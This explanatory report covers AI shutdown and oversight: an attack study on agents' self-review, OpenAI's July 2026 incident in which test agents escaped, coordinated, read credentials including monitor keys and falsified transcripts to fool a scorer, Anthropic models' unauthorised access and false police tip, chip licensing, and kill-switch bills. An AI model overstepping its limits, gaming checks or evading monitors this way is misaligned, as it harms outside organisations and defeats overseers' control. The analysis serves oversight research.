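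Extra rules did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. In the benchmark's shop tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent with the added rules. The drop could be chance, and a bug in one of the rules explained most of it. The easiest place to put a rule is often inside the tool, where an agent cannot avoid it by reaching the tool another way.

### Acting on safety warnings

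When no one can write the rule as code, developers may use a language model to judge instead. In one common design, the model drafts, reviews and revises its own plan. The review can include a warning that a step looks dangerous, but the surrounding program may just record the warning and continue.

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, measured what happens when the program has to obey a reviewer's warnings. Wang inserted a harmful step into an agent's plan and put it back whenever the agent revised the plan. With the same reviewer, the program only recorded warnings in one set of runs and ended the run at the first warning in the other.

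The attack succeeded in 48.3 per cent of runs when warnings were advisory and in 10.8 per cent when they forced a halt. This one-line code change therefore prevented more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The forced halt also wrongly stopped four of 250 runs with harmless plans. All four plans contained cautious phrases, such as a reminder to check the user's permission, which the reviewer wrongly flagged as signs of danger.

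The reason is simple arithmetic. If the reviewer notices a harmful step with probability *p*<sub>d</sub>, and the program acts on a warning with probability *p*<sub>e</sub>, then the chance of a stop in one review is

*p*<sub>d</sub> × *p*<sub>e</sub>.

If the program ignores every warning, the reviewer stops no harmful steps, whether it catches 90 or 99 per cent of them. Wang puts the attack's success rate at 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>*p*<sub>e</sub> or more, which would be nearly 100 per cent when the program ignores warnings. The measured rate of 48.3 per cent is much lower because many attacks fail for other reasons, such as the agent dropping the harmful step while revising the plan.

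Wang also concludes that no major framework acts on such warnings by default, but the evidence for this is weaker. For two of the five frameworks, AutoGen and LangChain, Wang read the code of old versions and then ran imitations of their loops instead of the frameworks themselves. Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with the framework that Khan tested. The experiment still shows how much difference a forced halt makes, regardless of which products currently include one.

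The attacks that still succeeded revealed two weaknesses. First, the program sometimes couldn't read the verdict, because it searched the review for a clear statement that the plan was unsafe and some models hedged or used a different format. Second, attacks succeeded far more often on other tasks. With forced halts switched on, they succeeded in 31.7 per cent of runs against Grok 4.3 on a larger set of tasks, and in 47.3 per cent against Grok 4 on a separate benchmark. The rate for both models had been below 1 per cent on the original tasks.

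A fail-safe program would treat an unreadable verdict as a warning and halt. If a model hedges as often as Grok 4.3 did, this might also stop much of its legitimate work. Wang instead trained a small language model to read unclear verdicts. On artificial examples, it let 0.71 per cent of attacks through, compared with 15 per cent for a list of keywords. But when it was unclear which part of the plan a verdict referred to, the trained model also halted every harmless task.

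The other weakness was the reviewer. Wang tested ten open models on harmful steps worded in many ways. The best, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, missed between 12 and 16 per cent of them, depending on the wording. The strongest planner of the ten, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to reason at length, missed at least 96 per cent, so choosing a more capable model does not by itself produce a better reviewer. A forced halt would be almost worthless with that version of Llama as the reviewer, because there would be hardly any warnings to trigger it.

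Using another company's model as the reviewer did not help either. In a comparison of only three models, with forced halts throughout, attacks succeeded in 4.5 per cent of runs when a model reviewed its own plan and in 10.3 per cent when a different company's model did. Wang suspects that companies train their models on similar examples of danger, so the models overlook the same things. Shared causes of failure also limit the benefit of a second pressure transmitter in a refinery.

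The best result came from adding a much simpler check. The program compared the agent's current plan with a clean version and halted if the two differed by more than a set amount. Together with the model's own review, this cut successful attacks to 1.1 per cent. When Wang let the attacker write eight versions of each harmful step and use whichever worked, the attacks got past the combined defence in 56 to 60 per cent of cases. The comparison measures only how much a plan has changed, so it can miss a harmful step that changes the plan very little.

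## Alarms and shutdown in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, people decided whether to act on a warning. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm two weeks earlier, and staff had let the test continue.

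The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards that restrict its products. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 that exchanged messages. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

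In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. For each main event, the table shows whether anyone noticed the trouble, whether anyone acted, and whether the stop was complete and lasting.

| Date | Noticed | Acted | Complete and lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Yes, a team saw forbidden messages and internet access | No | No stop |
| 27 June | Yes, an alarm reported a network scan | No, staff let the run continue | No stop |
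| 4–5 July | Yes, after a server failed | Yes, staff took the server offline and rebuilt it | No, agents were back on the internet by 8 July |
| 11–13 July | Not by OpenAI, but by Hugging Face | Yes, by Hugging Face | Only on Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | Yes, an alarm reported unusual use of credentials | Yes, after five and a half hours | No, staff found another copy of the model family on 29 July |

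### The alarm that staff overrode

On 27 June a security tool reported that something inside OpenAI's research network was trying to connect to one machine after another. Such an alarm can work by counting connection attempts, without any information about who is making them or why.

Responders traced the scan to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were also leaving one another messages on a shared software server. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but they may have thought a scan was normal for agents whose task was hacking.

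A watchdog connected directly to the run would have ended it that day. It would also have ended many harmless runs, because a test of hacking produces a lot of suspicious activity. Those needless stops would have done little harm, since a test can safely sit idle until somebody restarts it. OpenAI could therefore have accepted many of them, as lift designers accept doors that sometimes stop needlessly.

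Even earlier, in late May, an internal team had observed an agent using the message system, along with several cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the server failure in July did not know that the message system existed. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have".

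### A stop that lasted two days

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the software server made it fail. The failure acted as an accidental tripwire and led to an alert on 5 July. This time responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route used to gain that control. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

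At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. By the afternoon they were leaving messages on the rebuilt server too.

The rebuild had erased the old messages but not what the model had learned. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the first message system and the unintended internet access existed, and its agents found new ways to get both. Restarting the tests therefore brought back much of the original problem. The owners of the Petro Rabigh refinery similarly restarted their plant while malware was still in its controllers.

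Requiring someone to explain each trip before a restart might have helped the refinery, but it might not have been enough at OpenAI. The responders there had a correct explanation of how agents had gained control of the server. It did not cover why agents taking a test were attacking the server at all, so it gave staff little reason to expect another attempt by a different route.

### Hugging Face detects the intruders

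The intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, and OpenAI lists no alarm of its own on those days. Hugging Face detected the intruders, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) largely credits AI for this. A language model sorts through the company's security records to separate real signals from everyday noise, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. The model had to judge which combination of small oddities mattered, but it didn't need access to the agents' reasoning.

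Hugging Face then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' security teams made contact. But Hugging Face could not reach the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers.

The intruders also had most of a weekend to work. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its weekend response had been slower.

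Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters wrongly blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruders were its agents.

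It is unclear what slowed the agents down at OpenAI's end. Wijk and colleagues found that many runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, but could not establish why. A fixed time limit on each run would not explain it, because the runs came from two batches that started at different times. OpenAI's timeline lists no shutdown that day, so there is no good reason to credit a watchdog with the slowdown.

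OpenAI quotes several agents that recognised the activity as unethical and refused to join in. Another agent paused because it doubted it had permission to act on an outside company's systems, but resumed after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The pause was entirely in-band, meaning that nothing outside the agents enforced it.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12.03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual activity involving the software server's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17.37.

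In between, at 14.43, agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys. An agent created an administrator account at 16.48, and an agent completed its test task at 17.34, three minutes before the shutdown began. Knight Capital's engineers made the same mistake in 2012, when they looked for the fault in their router while it was still trading.

The stored passwords and keys included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but an intruder with them might have been able to silence or falsify later alarms. The watchdog and the systems it protected depended on the same store of credentials. Similar shared weaknesses undermine backup channels in chemical plants. In this incident, the alarm had gone off 2 hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the store.

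### Finding everything that had to stop

What the agents had created remained in place after their runs ended. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. The account from 16.48 remained until 00.55, more than seven hours after the shutdown began. Staff also had to remove files that agents had left on another company's storage service.

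On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different OpenAI model, found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the server. Stopping every copy of the first model would not have prevented this.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all launches of ExploitGym. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the family of research models was shut down. They had also locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 29 July, OpenAI found that another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family was still handling a small amount of traffic, and shut it down.

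OpenAI does not report that this copy did any harm or tried to hide. But the company could shut down only the copies it knew about, and its list was incomplete. A lease would work better here because it would stop even a forgotten copy. If each copy had needed a new lease every 24 hours, and OpenAI had issued none to this family after 23 July, the forgotten checkpoint would have stopped by the end of 24 July.

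OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or test. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product with a similar aim, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. Both can make shutdowns faster and broader, but someone still has to decide to use them, and they have to cover every copy of the agent.

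### Did OpenAI need better alarms?

Supporters of simple watchdogs can draw a strong argument from the timeline. The network-scan alarm sounded 14 days before the intrusion, and the server failed a week before it. Detecting either problem required no understanding of the agents. People decided not to act after the scan, and they restarted too soon after the failure. In terms of Wang's formula, OpenAI was weaker at acting on warnings than at detecting trouble. A fixed rule that any network scan ends the test would have left the on-call staff no decision to make.

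But no simple alarm showed what the activity meant. Scans, server failures and odd uses of credentials can all have innocent causes. Staff did not connect the activity with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learning that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The failed rebuild also suggests that an automatic stop on 27 June might have achieved little if OpenAI had restarted the test two days later.

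OpenAI's proposed remedy is to have AI monitors read the agents' reasoning. Its models write out a chain of thought as they work, and another model can search it for signs of deception or attempts to get around security. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but it had not connected them to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have been quick enough.

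This test was done in hindsight, after OpenAI had used its investigation's findings to make the monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. We would expect monitors improved this way to catch the same incident, but they might do worse on a different one. A page would also have helped only if the staff had acted on it, which they did not do on 27 June.

OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its hindsight test either. According to Wijk and colleagues, the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 runs and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would receive 30 false alarms and might start to dismiss real ones. Axios reports that in Anthropic's own tests, AI monitors never caught half of 40 simulated attacks in ten trials.

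Understanding the agents is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing on an investigation that included reviewing about 1,300 transcripts and running experiments. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Flagging suspicious passages is easier, but a monitor that does only that still costs far more to run than a rule that counts connections.

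The agents can interfere with the evidence too. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its monitors read. Both statements can be true, because an accurate log can record a command that did something different from what it appeared to do. The agents' tricks were mostly aimed at the test's automatic scorer, and the agents described them openly in their reasoning. Agents that left such plans out of their reasoning would be much harder for a monitor to catch.

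People had already worked out part of what the activity meant without AI. The team in May had seen the messages and the internet access, and the responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the server as a message board. If there had been a written rule to end any run with unauthorised contact between test agents, either group could have applied it without knowing what the agents intended.

That rule would have been harder to automate. After the rebuild, the agents left their messages in a different form, so a check written for the original form might have missed them. OpenAI could have banned test agents from creating anything on the server, but it would have had to anticipate every way that ordinary software installation could leave a message.

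The network-scan alarm was enough to stop the test in June, but OpenAI needed to understand the agents better to decide whether it could safely restart.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's reasoning monitors now feed a system designed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't confirm that the alarm is false within 30 minutes of being paged, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

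Under this rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Staff who are in doubt must now pause the run, which makes the human part of the system closer to fail-safe. If the rule had applied to the alarm at 12.03 on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by 12.33, more than two hours before agents read the stored passwords and keys.

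The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because the staff had traced the alarm to its cause and judged that the run could continue. The alarm was accurate, so they could not have dismissed it as false under a strict reading of the rule, but a looser reading could have let them do so because scanning seemed normal in a hacking test.

OpenAI is therefore also defining which behaviours staff must report to more senior people. The list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had happened by 27 June. New rules will set out who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These rules may matter more than the time limit, given how quickly OpenAI resumed testing in July.

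Fast agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, agents obtained Hugging Face credentials at 04.38 and had shared them with other agents by 05.04, 26 minutes later. The rule allows the activity to continue while staff investigate. OpenAI could avoid this by pausing the run before investigating, though each false alarm would then cause a short delay.

OpenAI is also working on a system that would treat the paged staff's reply as a heartbeat, ending tests automatically if none arrives within a short time. This would help if the responder is asleep or has lost phone signal, but not if they answer promptly and make the wrong decision.

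OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the delay and prevent staff from overriding a correct alarm, but staff also couldn't catch a false alarm before it caused an unnecessary shutdown. Such a shutdown usually does little harm if the test can be restarted.

These rules help only if the monitor is connected. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, uses tools in training or tests. It requires them for its more capable Astra models whenever those models use tools, for any purpose.

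### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's problem in 2026 was mainly noticing its models' unwanted actions. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes Claude models taking such actions on real websites. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, but it found at least one of them very late.

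Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam and had not passed it on to investigators, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

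According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to buy anything, sign up for or log in to websites, give out personal details or send anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid submitting forms. They were also in-band, meaning they were part of the model's input and relied on the model to follow them. A program outside the model that blocked every form submission would have stopped the tip to police without having to judge whether it was true.

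Anthropic had already missed a more serious case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search overlooked, and it was discovered only in August.

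Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan made the job manageable by selecting the 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. A search like this can't stop an agent, because it examines transcripts of what the agent has already done.

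A company also cannot rely on victims to raise the alarm the way Hugging Face did. Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic has built a monitor that checks running tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitor can only stop what it recognises, but when it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent therefore does nothing more while staff investigate, unlike under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

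After the October findings, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Cutting access does not require a monitor to tell a harmless form from a harmful one, but it rules out tests that need the live web.

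## Off switches for AI chips and data centres

Anthropic could cut its tests off from the internet because it controlled the computers that ran them. Control is often split among several companies. One may develop a model, another may rent out the chips, and others may supply the network connection and electricity. Feldgoise and colleagues note that whoever can operate a kill switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the system it stops.

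### Five places to make the cut

The times in this table are rough, and they start when the holder of the switch decides to act.

| Where | Who holds the switch | How fast it acts | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Whoever issued the password or key | Seconds, or until an existing login expires | Other programs using the same credential |
| Model access | The company running the model | Seconds for new requests | Other customers, if the company can't tell them apart |
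| Network | The data centre or an internet provider | Seconds to minutes | Everything else on the connection |
| Chip | The data centre, or whoever licenses the chip | At once if unplugged, or when the licence runs out | Every program sharing the chip |
| Building power | The data centre or the electricity company | Seconds, once backup power is off too | Everything in the building |

A broader cutoff disrupts more but requires less information. An operator can cut a building's power knowing only that the agent is somewhere inside, whereas an issuer can cancel the agent's credential only if it knows which one the agent is using.

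A stop can affect many more people than intended when the company carrying it out lacks information about its users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

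Cutting the network stops the agent from reaching outside systems but leaves it running. It can still act on any machine on its side of the cut, and it may carry on where it left off when somebody restores the connection. But investigators can examine it while it is still running, whereas cutting the power erases the machines' working memory.

An electricity company that disconnected a data centre might not stop anything for hours or days, because batteries and generators take over when the mains supply fails. Somebody on site would have to switch off the backup power as well.

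Feldgoise and colleagues argue that the right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the criminal's network address or account. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take several broader cuts by organisations that have to coordinate, and someone has to check afterwards that the cuts worked.

### A chip that needs a licence to run

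An operator can unplug only the chips it can find and reach. Chip licensing would remove the need to find them, because hardware in each chip would stop it from running unless someone kept renewing its authorisation.

The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes two proposals for off switches for AI chips, both made that year by American think tanks with export controls in mind. RAND called its version "offline licensing". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed "operating licenses", under which data centres would periodically renew the keys that keep their chips unlocked. RAND also suggested limiting which chips can work together, so that American companies could export products such as games consoles without buyers combining the chips into a supercomputer. The Center for Data Innovation considered this much narrower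 and less controversial than licensing.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) sets out how a licensed chip could work. The chip contains many small circuits called security blocks, and each one controls a simple but essential operation. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero, so its part of the chip can't run.
2. The block produces a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer.
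3. If the issuer approves, it returns a licence that covers this number and carries a digital signature that only the issuer can make.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip also stops if the issuer loses its connection or no longer exists, so the design is fail-safe.

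The block counts operations instead of hours, so it does not need a clock that an agent might set back. The time until the chip stops is

time remaining = allowance ÷ operations per second.

A block that performs a billion operations a second would use up an allowance of 86.4 trillion in a day. At half that speed, the allowance would last two days. The issuer therefore knows how much more work the chip will do, but not when it will stop.

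Spreading many locks across the chip makes the restriction harder to remove. Some locks might control addition, and others the messages passed between parts of the chip. A fault in any part would spoil the overall computation, so an attacker could not free the chip by disabling a single lock.

These blocks need no information about the program the chip is running, so they would stop a highly capable agent as easily as a simple program. But if the issuer automatically renewed the licence of every approved chip, the blocks would stop stolen or smuggled chips but not a harmful agent running on an approved chip. Licensing would also not affect chips already in use, which were made without these blocks.

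### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building off switches into them. In a blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that had built-in access for the government and was soon found by researchers to have flaws. Reber considers software for remotely locking a lost phone different, because the phone's owner chooses to use it and can turn it off.

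A licensing design addresses part of this objection. The blocks accept only signed licences, and a licence can only add to an allowance, so an attacker could not use one to read a customer's data or take over the chip. The chip stores only the issuer's public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so taking a chip apart would not reveal how to forge a licence.

The rest of the objection is harder to answer. An attacker could stop the chips without breaking the cryptography, simply by blocking the licences. If thousands of data centres that now fail independently all depended on one issuer, an attack on the issuer's servers could eventually shut them all down.

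Longer licences reduce this danger but weaken the switch. If each licence covered 30 days of work, the issuer would have up to a month to recover from an attack, but an agent could run for up to a month after the issuer decided to stop it. With one-minute licences, like the authorising messages that Nitzberg suggested, the agent would stop almost at once, but a two-minute fault at the issuer would shut down every data centre.

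A designer could use voting, as chemical plants do. Three organisations would each hold a key, and a chip would need signatures from any two of them to keep running. An attacker would have to block two organisations to stop the chips, or steal two keys to keep a forbidden chip running. The keys would have to be stored where no agent could reach them. In July, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 stored passwords and keys.

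Congress has also considered a less drastic measure. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would help the authorities find smuggled chips but would not let them shut the chips down, so Nvidia's warning about remote shutdowns would not apply.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Recent bills focus on the companies that run AI models rather than on the chips. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the best known of them on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu's copy of the text is dated 13 July, before the break-in became public, so the incident can't have been what originally prompted the bill.

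The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year. Without revision, a fixed threshold would miss more and more capable models as training became cheaper.

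Each company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

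The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. In Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors describe this as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must first determine that one of four kinds of "covered incident" has already occurred, but broader in that the incident need not have harmed anyone.

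| Covered incident | What the department would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | The size of the harm and its cause |
| Something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Why the shutdown failed |
| The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | What the system was hiding |
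| Loss of control | What goal the system was pursuing, and what its developer or operator intended |

Loss of control means the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

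An access log might be enough to show that a model had reached its own weights. But to show that a model had concealed an intention, investigators would have to understand its behaviour well enough to tell deception from error. The bill therefore combines a simple switch with some conditions that are very hard to assess, and leaves officials to assess them.

The process could also be slow. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, while the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted three days. A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through audits, remote data or inspections. Verification matters because a company's report of a shutdown can be wrong. OpenAI found another working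 copy six days after staff had reported that every job using the model family had been shut down.

A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. That is more than the daily revenue of any company with annual revenue below about $7.3 billion. A larger company could in principle find it cheaper to pay than to stop, although the government could also take it to court.

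The bill might not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July breach began inside a test. One of the models was also unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. A court might have to decide. A clearer bill would end the exemption as soon as a system acts outside the test environment.

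At the end of November, the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### Other bills and California's order

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, apparently Senate bill 5417, which would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that only its developer could decide to use. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, did so, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

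*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. It also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the act's supporters, said that agents were running loose in networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them". An operator has to know which agent to stop before using a kill switch, so standards that made agents easier to identify would help.

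California's executive order of 18 September did not create a switch either. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom told two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how the law could require one. Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024. In the order, he also asked how to add losses of control to the incidents that companies must report. Jason Goldman, one of four outside experts on a panel that advised the agencies, said the order raised the question of "whether a model can be reliably shut down" (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026)).

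The resulting recommendations go further than either federal approach in some respects. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that companies develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers would examine models during training as well as after release, so the rules might cover an incident like OpenAI's. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their successors. The recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

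A federal law could still displace California's. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors later summarised it as letting states keep stricter rules. Lieu also wants any federal standard to be a minimum that states can exceed.

### Government power and disruption

Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, which might apply to search engines and medical software. According to The Express Tribune, he asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

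The House bill's thresholds would exclude most medical programs, since few cost $100 million to train. But a hospital's prescription checker might run on a large company's model, and it would stop working if the government shut that model down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses generally, and McEachran advises them to plan for a shutdown. The bill provides for backups and earlier versions, but these would help only if hospitals had tested them beforehand. An earlier version of the model might also have the fault that led to the shutdown order.

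Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the switches, what they would turn off and when their use would be justified. The House bill's definition of loss of control partly supports this criticism. Almost any serious malfunction could count as pursuing an unintended goal, so an official who wanted to punish a company might find a pretext. The bill requires the action to be proportionate and the Secretary to report each order to Congress, but no judge has to approve an order before it takes effect. California's proposal raises a similar concern, because state officials could shut down systems they "deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

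Supporters reply that leaving the decision to companies is riskier. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Vermeer told Hall that companies might not do so even if they could, because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors: "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch". An unnecessary shutdown mostly hurts the company, but outsiders may suffer most of the harm if it fails to make a necessary one. This is a good argument for letting somebody outside the company order a shutdown, at least when the danger extends beyond its own customers.

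The June export controls also show that the government can already cut off a model by other means. A law could make that power more predictable by defining what triggers it, requiring the government to consider milder steps, and allowing appeals. To limit abuse, Congress could make emergency orders expire after a few days unless a court renewed them. The government could then act in an emergency without waiting for a judge, but would have to justify a long shutdown in court.

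Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond, and that without the right policies "they have no prayer in a kill switch system". Nitzberg said people may have to decide before they have all the information. A written rule would help with this, and might have helped at OpenAI in June. For example, it could require an immediate pause after unauthorised access to a model's weights, and leave the decision about a longer shutdown until investigators know more.

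### Copies that keep running

Even a timely and lawful shutdown order stops only the copies of a model that the recipient controls. If somebody steals a model's weights and runs them on another company's computers, the developer can shut down every server it owns without affecting the stolen copy. The same is true of copies of models whose weights anyone can download.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that capable models may copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that they have already been caught trying all three. An escaped copy of a large model would need many specialised chips to run, so it would have to find a data centre with spare capacity and use it without attracting attention. This limits where it could hide, though a capable agent might rent the computers with stolen money.

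Finding most of the copies is not enough. If responders find each copy with probability *p*, independently of the others, they find all *n* copies with probability

*p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

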